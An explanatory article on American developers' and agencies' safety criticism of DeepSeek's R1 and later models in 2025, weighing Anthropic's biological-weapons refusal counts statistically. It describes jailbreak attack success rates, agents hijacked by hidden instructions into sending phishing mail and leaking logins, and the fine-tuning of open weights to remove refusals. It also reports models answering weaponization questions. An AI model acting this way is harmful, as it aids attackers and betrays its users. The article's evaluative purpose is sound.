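# American developers' safety criticism of DeepSeek's models in 2025

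## What was DeepSeek R1, and what does it mean to call a model unsafe?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence laboratory in Hangzhou, China. According to IBM's *DeepSeek*, it grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that three computer scientists founded in 2016. DeepSeek makes large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which came close to the best American models at a small fraction of their price. Over the following months American developers, the networking company Cisco and the US government warned that DeepSeek's models were unsafe. They used the word for at least four different complaints, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

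### R1 and its reception

R1 is a reasoning model. Before it answers, it writes out intermediate steps and can go back to correct mistakes in them. OpenAI had introduced this type of model with o1 in 2024 but did not disclose o1's inner workings. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) said in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that R1 drew attention because it was the first reasoning model that people could easily access. DeepSeek (2025) said R1 matched o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning, while Clark estimated that it was about six months behind the American frontier.

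DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, which it put online on the day of the announcement, according to the press release in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and R1 has 671 billion of them. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further. DeepSeek chose the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. It also invited other developers to distil R1, that is, to train their own models on its outputs, and published six smaller models it had made this way.

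Many people called R1 open source, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to the term. He told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in February 2025 that a model has no source code to read, "just a bunch of numbers". This matters for safety because nobody can look through R1's 671 billion numbers and see how it will respond to a request for malware. Anyone making a claim about R1's safety has to test the model, and the claim's reliability depends on the quality of the test.

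Most people used DeepSeek's free chatbot app rather than running the weights themselves. The app rapidly topped the app-store rankings, and the policy researcher Tim Fist told Congress that it had over 800 million uses in March 2025. Developers could also pay to use DeepSeek's API, which let their own software send text to the model on DeepSeek's servers and get the answer back. On 29 January, the security firm HiddenLayer compared prices and found that a million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) cost $2.19 from R1 and $60 from o1, about 27 times as much.

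Two days before that comparison, shares in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had fallen 17%. Nusca (2025) reported in *DeepSeek* that the fall wiped out roughly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. DeepSeek had said that it developed its model in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost. If that was the cost of a frontier model, the sums American companies were spending on chips looked hard to justify. Amodei thought people had misread the figure. He told Schneider that the cost of a model of a given quality had been falling roughly fourfold a year and that R1 fit that trend; the news was that a Chinese company had reached that point. Amodei runs a rival company and had reason to play R1 down, but he also said DeepSeek had joined the small group of companies able to train models near the frontier.

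R1 posed a more direct problem for OpenAI and Anthropic because they sell access to models whose weights they keep secret. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Nusca's newsletter that capable and very cheap open models could lead companies to stop using OpenAI at scale. Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, did not think the American developers were in deep trouble. On 31 January, OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, which *AISN 47*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, presented as OpenAI's response to R1. By March, Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, was telling the White House that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

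Three later models also matter to the dispute. DeepSeek (2026) dates R1-0528, a revision of R1, to 28 May 2025, and V3.1 to 21 August 2025. The revision improved R1's mathematics, programming and logic, according to NVIDIA, which hosts a copy. In April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced a preview of V4 Pro, a much larger model with 1.6 trillion parameters, again with open weights. The finished version followed on 13 August, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026).

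### Harmful answers: able and willing

Lehane's submission to the White House is a good example of how critics combined different complaints. In a single paragraph he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, that Chinese law requires the company to comply with demands for user data, and that its models "more willingly generate how-to's for illicit and harmful activities" such as identity fraud. The first claim is a forecast of what the party might order, and the second concerns data the company holds. Only the third describes something a tester can measure by prompting the model.

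The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines to answer. A tester draws up a list of requests, puts each one to the model in plain words and counts the refusals. If the model declines 30 out of 40, its refusal rate is 75%. The result depends heavily on the list, because requests that sound alarming but ask only for information found in an encyclopedia will make a permissive model look worse than it is.

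Researchers run capability evaluations to test what a model can do, because a refusal rate doesn't measure how good its answers are. Clark's colleagues at Anthropic tested the R1 models on finding software flaws, speeding up the training of another model, and biology, and scored the results separately from the refusals. It is harder to establish uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of doing something compared with their chance without it. A correct answer gives little uplift if anyone can find it in a textbook.

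What a model is able to do is separate from what it is willing to do, where "willing" means only how often it complies. A model may comply with every request but get the science wrong, or have the knowledge but decline to give it. Anthropic's position was that R1 was willing but not very able. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) reported that R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was plain, and stated in the same paragraph that DeepSeek's model had no direct capabilities relevant to national security. Clark repeated both points in his written answers to Congress in September, *Questions for the Record* (2025), where he wrote that the R1 models could do nothing that would create materially new national security risks, yet frequently complied with harmful requests.

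Amodei worried anyway because AI was progressing quickly. He told Schneider that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous" in this way, but that they might be later in 2025 or in 2026, and he urged DeepSeek to take the matter seriously before then. One objection is that anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. Refusals therefore do little to stop a determined person with an open model, and the danger depends mostly on what the model can do. Amodei came close to this view in the same interview when, asked whether it matters that a model is open or closed, he said that a model which is not very powerful is "not concerning either way".

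### Jailbreaks, hijacking and safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Even a model that refuses nearly every plainly worded harmful request may be vulnerable to one. The standard measure of this vulnerability is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained an answer, so a higher rate is worse. Cisco, whose researchers tested R1 with colleagues from the University of Pennsylvania, defined it as the percentage of harmful behaviours for which they found a jailbreak.

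Under that definition, repeated attempts can raise the attack success rate. Suppose a program tries 20 wordings of each of 50 requests and gets an answer at least once for 40 of them. The attack success rate is 80%, even though most of the individual attempts may have failed. Cisco also counted any affirmative answer as a success, whether or not the instructions would have worked. A high attack success rate is therefore evidence of a model's willingness to answer under attack, but it doesn't measure the model's ability to give instructions that work. The rate also can't be calculated from the refusal rate, because a model might decline 95% of plain requests and still answer almost all of them under attack.

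Agent hijacking is a different failure from jailbreaking, although critics often mention the two together. An AI agent is a model that acts on its user's behalf, for instance by reading email or running programs. In a hijacking, someone hides instructions in an email or document, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task. The user, who means harm in a jailbreak, is the victim in a hijacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, simulated such attacks. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

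Developers defend against all this at two levels. Model-level safeguards are trained into the model and come with its weights. System-level safeguards are filters and monitoring that the provider runs around the model. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google limit access through their APIs and monitor use in real time. DeepSeek's website for developers now lists "model safety" as a separate service, next to web search and text-to-speech.

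A downloaded model doesn't include the provider's filters, so whoever runs it has to add their own or go without. A test that compares a downloaded model without filters to a commercial product with them therefore measures the filters as well as the models. CSIS criticized DeepSeek because users can alter the model's safety mechanisms, but that is true of every model with open weights, including American ones, and it would be true of R1 even if DeepSeek had trained it to refuse everything on Cisco's list.

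### Data in China, and Chinese censorship

The complaint about data concerns DeepSeek's service. The company's privacy policy states that it stores user data in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence agencies. CSIS said that the login page contained code linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the United States has banned over its ties to the Chinese military. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked the app or banned it from government devices, and NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use it. Carelessness also put users' data at risk. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database containing users' chats.

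None of this applies to a person who runs the weights locally. The weights are a file of numbers. A program on the user's own computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights many times, and turns the result back into text. No step sends anything to DeepSeek, and the program works without an internet connection. OpenAI proposed a ban on Chinese-made models that violate privacy, but Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, noted that it was unclear whether the company meant DeepSeek's API, its open models or both, since the open models contain no mechanism for passing on user data.

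Few people own a computer that can hold 671 billion parameters. Those who tried "R1" at home often had one of the six distilled models, which IBM calls fundamentally different from R1 despite the name. But a company can rent the hardware or use a copy that someone else runs. Google Cloud offers the May 2025 version with all processing in the United States (*DeepSeek R1 (0528)*). CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on rented cloud chips. No matter who owns the server, an agent with internet access can still leak its user's passwords to an attacker who hijacks it, because the fault lies in the model.

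The source of censorship is harder to identify, because it could come from a filter around the model or from the model's training. Only a slant from training remains when someone runs the weights elsewhere. The DeepSeek chatbot changed the subject when users asked what happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, recounted that it replied accurately when one user asked about "Tank Man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks, and told it to use special characters. Anthropic and CAISI both reported a slant in the models themselves. Clark described a test in which R1-0528 acted as an online content moderator and followed known CCP restrictions, with only minimal instructions about what to remove.

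Whether to count such a slant as a safety problem is partly a matter of taste. It could mislead readers and skew the decisions of any company that uses the model to sort or moderate text. But it doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and a model without it could still answer every dangerous question.

### Who said what in 2025

- 31 January: Cisco reported that R1 had failed to block a single harmful request in its jailbreak test.
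- February: Amodei told Schneider that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests on biological weapons.
- 6 March: Anthropic told the White House that R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, and asked for more government testing of AI models.
- 13 March: Lehane, for OpenAI, called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and its models a risk to privacy and security.
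- 25 June: Clark told a House committee that DeepSeek's models carried the same risks as American ones without the measures that reduce them.
- 30 September: CAISI found DeepSeek's models less capable than American ones, easier to hijack and jailbreak, and more prone to repeat CCP narratives, as NIST announced.

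## What did Anthropic say about R1 and biological weapons, and what had it measured?

Anthropic made its claim about DeepSeek and biological weapons four times in 2025: in an interview in February, a filing to the White House in March, testimony to Congress in June and written answers to Congress in September. In February, Amodei said DeepSeek's model had no defences at all. In June, Anthropic told Congress that a revised version, R1-0528, had refused four of 24 questions. Anthropic has given refusal counts only for those questions, and DeepSeek had not yet released R1-0528 when Amodei first made the claim.

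### The wording, from February to September

When Schneider asked Amodei whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek, Amodei described Anthropic's national security tests, which check whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information. The website Lawfare carried the interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (2025), on 5 February, sixteen days after R1's release.

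Amodei described a test of capability, but the finding of "no blocks" concerns R1's willingness to answer. He did not say that R1 had shown more dangerous knowledge than any earlier model, though a listener could easily have drawn that conclusion. In the very next sentence, he said that current models were not "literally dangerous in this way."

He also left out nearly everything a listener would need to check the remark. He didn't say which version of "the DeepSeek models" he meant, give a number, or name any of the models that had done better. The word "blocks" could mean either refusals trained into the model or a provider's filter, which downloaded models don't include.

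Anthropic was more careful in its filing a month later. It named R1, described its own tests as early, and wrote that the model had answered "most" questions about biological weaponization. This is a weaker claim than Amodei's, because a model with no blocks would have refused none of them. Amodei may have been speaking loosely, R1 may have failed on some questions without refusing them, or Anthropic may have run a different set by then. The filing deserves more weight because Anthropic wrote it for the government, while Amodei was answering an open-ended question in conversation.

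Clark gave figures on 25 June, in an addendum to his testimony. He described both versions of R1 as uninhibited and said they rarely refused questions about biological weapons, but his count, four refusals out of 24, was for R1-0528 alone. Anthropic has given no such count for the R1 released in January. Clark also reported that both versions, when rating online content, were harsher on material that criticized governments for human rights violations, including the governments of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. He gave no figures for this bias.

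By September other people were stating the finding more strongly than Anthropic's numbers supported. Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan wrote, in a question to Clark, that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark replied with the same counts as in June, when the two Claude models had let through 11 and 12 of the 24 questions, but he did not correct her. His own wording also varied. He wrote in one answer that the R1 models "frequently complied" with harmful requests, and in another that R1-0528 responded freely to questions about producing biological weapons. If every question it didn't refuse counts as answered, R1-0528 answered 20 of 24, or 83%. That supports "most" and "frequently" but not Amodei's "no blocks whatsoever", though he was speaking before DeepSeek released R1-0528.

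### Twenty-four questions

Anthropic's 24 questions about biological weaponization were expert-level, and experts had rated them as concerning. Anthropic put them to R1-0528 and to two models from its Claude 4 family, which then consisted of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. One Claude model refused 13 questions and the other refused 12, but Clark did not say which was which. The refusal counts in the table below are Anthropic's, and the other figures are calculated from them using standard formulas.

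| Model | Refused | 95% interval | Fisher's exact test against R1-0528 | Paired test against R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 of 24 (17%) | 7–36% | | |
| Claude 4 model | 13 of 24 (54%) | 35–72% | p = 0.015 | p between 0.004 and 0.049 |
| Claude 4 model | 12 of 24 (50%) | 31–69% | p = 0.03 | p between 0.008 and 0.077 |

The intervals treat the 24 questions as a sample from a much larger pool of similar ones and give the range of refusal rates on that pool that would fit the result. They are wide because there are so few questions. R1-0528 might refuse as few as one such question in 14, or more than one in three. The gap between it and the Claude model with 13 refusals was 37.5 percentage points in the sample, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 58 points.

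Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance alone could have produced a gap like this. In 48 responses combined, one Claude model refused 13 times and R1-0528 refused 4 times. If those 17 refusals were spread at random over the 48 responses, a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 4, in either direction, would occur about 1.5% of the time. For the Claude model with 12 refusals, the figure is 3%. Researchers conventionally treat anything under 5% as unlikely to be luck, so R1-0528 probably refuses such questions less often than either Claude model.

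This test assumes, however, that each model got separate questions, and here all three got the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide written at Anthropic, recommended comparing models question by question in such cases. Nearly every model refuses some alarming questions and answers others that seem innocent, and a paired comparison removes the noise this variation adds. With pairing and several answers averaged for each question, researchers can detect differences several times smaller, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025).

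A paired test of refusals uses only the questions that one model refused and the other didn't. Suppose that the Claude model with 13 refusals refused all four of the questions that R1-0528 refused. The two then disagreed on nine questions, all of which Claude refused. The chance of nine coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.004. If the two models instead refused entirely different questions, they disagreed on 17, split 13 to 4, and p rises to 0.049. For the Claude model with 12 refusals, p stays below 0.05 as long as it and R1-0528 refused at least two of the same questions.

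Anthropic has not published the question-by-question results that would settle this, but a later test gives a hint. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at SecureBio, a biosecurity group in Massachusetts, that put 398 hazardous biology questions to 52 models. More cautious models tended to refuse nearly all the questions that less cautious models refused, and others too. If that also held for Anthropic's questions, Claude refused most of the four that R1-0528 refused, and the true paired result is near the stronger end of the range.

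The count is still fragile, because if Anthropic's graders had marked one more of R1-0528's responses as a refusal, the comparison with 12 refusals would have given p = 0.07 on Fisher's test. Models also respond differently to the same question on different tries. Miller advised asking each question several times, and Marshall and colleagues asked each of theirs ten times, but Clark did not say how many times Anthropic asked each question. The 24 questions may also have come in related groups, such as several about the same pathogen, and a model that refuses one question in a group is likely to refuse the others. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the margin of error on one reading test about three times as wide.

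Clark also told the committee that R1-0528 fell significantly below "the expected 50% refusal threshold" for such dangerous content. If Anthropic had set the threshold in advance, "significantly" is correct, because a model that refuses half of such questions would refuse four or fewer out of 24 less than once in a thousand tests. But Clark did not say who expected 50%, or why. A safe model should refuse nearly all 24 questions if they were all too dangerous to answer. If about half were legitimate science that sounds alarming, some of R1-0528's answers were not failures.

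One Claude model refused exactly half the questions, matching the 50 per cent threshold, and the other refused one more. If Anthropic chose the threshold after seeing those results, comparing R1-0528 with it adds nothing to comparing R1-0528 with Claude. In September, Clark repeated the counts without mentioning a threshold.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic published neither the questions nor its rules for grading the responses. Grading rules can change a count considerably. Marshall and colleagues scored a response as a refusal if it gave only generic information instead of what the user had asked for, and as an answer if it gave the substance along with warnings. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave models protein-design tasks and found that nine of 18 leading models both hedged and helped when a task involved the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins.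 Anthropic has not said how it would score such a response.

Anthropic also has not named the models Amodei was comparing R1 with when he called it the "worst". R1 might have done far worse than every other model, or only slightly worse than several of them. In Marshall and colleagues' 2026 results, DeepSeek-V3.1 came last of the 52 models, refusing 5.6% of the hazardous questions, but three models from the French company Mistral refused only 9% to 10%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models did about as badly as Mistral's. If Anthropic's ranking in early 2025 was at all similar, "worst" was accurate but somewhat misleading, because several other models did nearly as badly as R1.

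The meaning of the comparison depends most on whether Anthropic tested Claude with its filters on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2. ASL-3's stricter protections target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and include filters that screen users' requests and the model's replies. If those filters were on, Anthropic was comparing a protected product to DeepSeek's model with whatever protection that model had.

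The refusal counts suggest that the filters were off. When outside researchers used the two Claude models through Anthropic's API, Opus 4 refused far more often than Sonnet 4. Opus 4 refused just over 90% of Marshall and colleagues' hazardous questions, and Sonnet 4 refused 28%. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) set models three biological tasks, one with a concealed harmful purpose. Opus 4 refused that task more than 90% of the time, while Sonnet 4 never refused any of the three. In Anthropic's own test the two models were a single refusal apart, which is hard to explain if only one of them had its filters running.

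That would make the comparison with R1-0528 fairer, since it would compare the two models' trained refusals. It would also mean the Claude counts don't describe what a customer using Opus 4 would have encountered. But this is an inference from other people's questions, and Anthropic may have changed its filters between the middle of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Providers change them quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models from different companies after a few weeks, the refusal rates of three had changed by 12 to 28 points.

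### Could Anthropic have published more?

Anthropic had good reasons to keep the questions secret. A list of weaponization questions that worry experts would show an attacker what to ask about, and a set of correct answers would be more dangerous. Clark gave the committee another reason, that developers could game a public test. DeepSeek could train a model to refuse 24 known questions, and the model might still answer a new one.

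These reasons don't apply to the results. A table showing only whether each model refused or answered each question would contain no biology, and anyone could use it to run the paired test. Marshall and colleagues published such a chart for their 398 questions, along with their grading rules and the names of the models. They used a code for a sensitive topic that most models failed to recognise as dangerous. Organizations must apply to get the questions themselves for a legitimate evaluation.

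Such a grid would also have been unlikely to help an attacker more than what Anthropic had already said. Its chief executive had announced in an interview that a free model would answer questions about biological weapons, which was the most useful fact for someone looking for a compliant model. Knowing how a grader defined a refusal, or which Claude model refused 13 times, would not have helped that person.

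Ways of publishing part of a sensitive result were already in use. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), which said that some information from biological safety tests should go to the public, some only to trusted experts, and some to nobody outside the company. In May Anthropic released its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) with the sensitive parts removed. In August, between Clark's testimony and his written answers, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, because existing reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge a test's quality.

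Anthropic has disclosed much more about tests of its own models. Clark gave the refusal test on R1-0528 one sentence in June and two in September, whereas the system card for Claude 4, the long technical document released with it, has separate sections on virology tasks, questions about bioweapons knowledge and a trial of uplift. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarizes Anthropic's disclosures about that trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

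Clark gave counts that others can analyse, and a congressional addendum is not the place for a full methods section. But Anthropic could have published the full methods elsewhere. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), published less than two weeks after the White House filing, had described what the team that tested R1 learned from a year of testing across four model releases. The team later started its own blog. Anthropic's index of that blog, from June to November 2025, includes articles on a robot dog, hacking competitions and biological risk in general, but no evaluation of a DeepSeek model.

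## Could R1's answers have helped anyone build a biological weapon?

R1-0528 answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons. Those answers were dangerous only if they were correct, hard to find elsewhere and usable by the person asking. Few people could benefit from such answers, because the novices who need the most help can't tell a sound protocol from a plausible one that would fail, and a trained virologist who could spot the mistake needs the least help.

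In his September answers to Congress, Clark said the R1 models posed no "materially new national security risks." He added that uninhibited models could still help people with harmful projects that a properly safeguarded model would refuse.

### How much biology did R1 know?

In June, Clark had given total scores out of 100 for a set of evaluations on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens. The January R1 scored about 17 and R1-0528 about 22. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February, scored about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May, scored over 80. On most of Anthropic's other biodefence tests, R1-0528 did about as well as or worse than Anthropic's model from October 2024.

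By Anthropic's own numbers, Claude had far more knowledge that an attacker could use than R1 did. The company had hinted at this in its March filing to the White House, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Just before discussing R1, it wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development.

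Clark reported one exception, on the hardest questions from one evaluation about biological weaponization. The R1 and Claude models all beat human experts on these questions, and R1 beat the newest Claude models. He gave neither the scores nor the number of questions, so the result may be due to chance on a few questions. Refusals could also explain it, if Anthropic tested the ordinary Claude and marked each refusal as a wrong answer. Still, Clark told the committee that a model's capabilities would deserve national security consideration if it outscored frontier American models on Anthropic's evaluations, as R1 did on these questions.

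Outsiders can seldom check such figures. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They noted that people rarely learn how one company's model does on another's private tests, and they found no sign that DeepSeek had published any biological risk evaluation.

The best independent measurement of the January R1 is the Virology Capabilities Test, from April 2025. It has 322 questions, most of which describe a laboratory experiment and ask what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed questions from their own laboratory work, and the researchers removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The test is therefore a better check of the "hard to find elsewhere"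 condition than a textbook quiz would be.

eWeek reported that R1 scored 38.6%, compared with 43.8% for OpenAI's o3, 37.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.6% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

R1's win over virologists on this test is compatible with its score of 17 out of 100 on Anthropic's. Clark had described the original R1 as roughly level with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1's five-point lead over the later version of Sonnet could easily be luck. R1 can't read images, so it probably took only the 101 questions without them (39 right out of 101 is 38.6%). With so few questions, the margin of error is nine or ten points either way. The tests also cover different work, with this one testing how well a model troubleshoots experiments and Anthropic's testing whether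 it can design a pathogen or plan how to acquire one.

OpenAI tested R1-0528 while preparing to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model of its own. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing and to be as good at biology as they could make it, to find out the worst that someone could do with the model. On four SecureBio tests, that copy did about as well as o3 and only three to five points better than R1-0528 with a web browser. They did not give R1-0528 the same extra training, so its scores understate what a determined person could get out of it.

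So R1-0528 was fairly close to o3, a leading American model, at answering biology questions. But OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also had a reason to welcome a good score for R1-0528, because it was arguing that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download.

None of these tests had a person attempt laboratory work. Ho and Berg argued that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because real weapons work also takes hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory. By that reasoning, R1's score of 17 on Anthropic's tests is more informative than its 38.6% in virology. SecureBio pointed out that its test doesn't measure hazard as such, because the questions cover standard methods that researchers use every day and leave out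 material the authors considered too dangerous.

Researchers disagree about how much protection the need for hands-on skill provides. An earlier study by the think tank RAND found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) argued that three models from 2024 did increase the risk, and that safety assessments had relied too heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how thought to come only from practice, as a barrier. When tested, the models gave accurate instructions for technical steps that such assessments had treated as hard to put into words.

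RAND did not test R1, but one of the three models it did test was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which R1 at least matched in virology. If RAND is right, R1 could probably have given similar instructions. So could Llama 3.1 405B, another model RAND tested, which the American company Meta had released with open weights about six months before R1. Clark's phrase "materially new" would therefore be accurate even if R1 was dangerous, because the danger would already have existed.

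An uplift trial, in which some people use R1 and others use only the internet, would be better evidence than any of these scores. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no uplift trials for DeepSeek, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Multiplying willingness by ability

A refusal rate alone can mislead. R1-0528 answered 20 of the 24 questions in Anthropic's refusal test, or 83%, and scored 22 on the pathogen evaluations. The Claude 4 models answered about half of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80 on the evaluations. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the score gives about 18 for R1-0528 and 40 for Claude Sonnet 4. By this measure, someone would get about twice as much help from Claude Sonnet 4 as from R1-0528, even though Claude refused three times as often.

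That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that the model with fewer refusals must be more dangerous, but it doesn't measure risk, because the two numbers come from different tests. Claude may have refused exactly the questions where its knowledge would have done the most harm. A plan with 80% of its steps right can also fail as completely as one with 20% right, so adding up correct answers doesn't measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

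A different test can even reverse the order. Using virology scores instead of pathogen scores, R1 gets 32 and Claude gets 17. (This uses the January R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the refusal rates belong to later models than the scores do.)

The calculation may also count refusals twice. Anthropic may have measured the pathogen scores with Claude's safeguards removed, as in its uplift trial, in which case the score of 80 describes a model that no ordinary customer could use. If Anthropic tested the ordinary Claude instead, refusals had already lowered its score, and halving the score counts them again. R1-0528's score of 22 has the same problem if Anthropic tested the model as released.

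Finally, the sum leaves out what a provider can do after a model has answered. Anthropic can ban a user whose questions to Claude look suspicious, but DeepSeek can neither see how people use the weights they have downloaded nor take the weights back.

### What is a refusal worth in an open model?

Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss, which OpenAI had carefully trained to refuse. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer. Training that rewarded compliance brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% without lowering its score on a general science benchmark. With extra training in biology, the model scored above the expert level of roughly 20% on the same questions.

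OpenAI used its best training methods and assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. Removing refusals alone costs less, and other researchers had already done it to other open models. People had also published "uncensored" versions of R1 and of the smaller models distilled from it. If DeepSeek had trained R1 to refuse all 24 of Anthropic's questions, someone could have reversed that training and posted the result. A high refusal rate would therefore have protected the public less than the comparison with Claude suggests.

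There is a good argument that refusals would still have mattered. The attacker who would gain most from a model's help is a novice, who may not know how to retrain a model or that altered copies exist. If the original model refuses almost nothing, that person doesn't even have to look for an altered copy. Refusals would also have mattered more for the many people who used R1 through DeepSeek's app. They couldn't alter the weights on the company's servers, so they would have needed a jailbreak to get past a refusal, as they would with Claude.

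It is unclear how much this extra step deters anyone. Only one competent person needs to publish an altered copy, and someone who can't download it is unlikely to succeed at the laboratory work. Refusals in an open model probably stop impulsive and poorly informed users but do little against patient ones. DeepSeek could have provided that modest protection and mostly did not. But the knowledge an open model contains at release matters more than its refusals, because the developer can't fix a mistake afterwards.

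### Did Amodei's forecast come true?

Amodei told Schneider in February 2025 that models might become dangerous in this way later that year or in 2026. Developers did stop being able to rule out the danger in that period, but nobody has yet published a trial showing that a model enabled a novice to make a biological weapon.

Closed models raised this concern first. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Ho and Berg thought the precaution was largely justified, though they did not think existing tests were strong evidence that models could enable amateurs. In July OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. A year later, Marshall and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's safeguards reflected evidence that its models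 could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds. Claude Opus 4.8 remained below the company's next threshold, which concerns helping experts and creating novel weapons.

*The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on biosecurity, estimates that open models lag behind closed ones by about three months on average. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* from the American company Reflection AI compared 13 open-weight models, including its own model, Beam. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 52% on the text questions of a newer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.1% for experts. On a test of laboratory work with human pathogens that could serve as weapons, every model scored between 48% and 61%, compared with a reference score of 31% for experts.

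*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent improvement was concentrated in difficult tasks with a theoretical link to real-world risk. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on specialist biological software and found that they could take the first steps in operating it, which could lower the expertise an attacker needs.

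Reflection AI also ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An expert graded the plans, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. The company concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

The trial doesn't support so firm a conclusion. Every participant used an AI model, so the trial could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but couldn't measure how much either one helped. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, which Reflection AI treated as an outlier. But outliers are the main concern when a weapon could start a pandemic, and with one among ten participants, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. It's also unclear whether that person's plan would have worked, because nobody tested any of the plans in a laboratory.

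Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under the company's rules means that the model adds nothing material to what comparable open models already offer. OpenAI had relied partly on the same kind of comparison for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level without any of them failing the test. A developer using this standard in late 2026 compares its model with systems far more capable than R1.

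## What did the security firms' jailbreak tests show?

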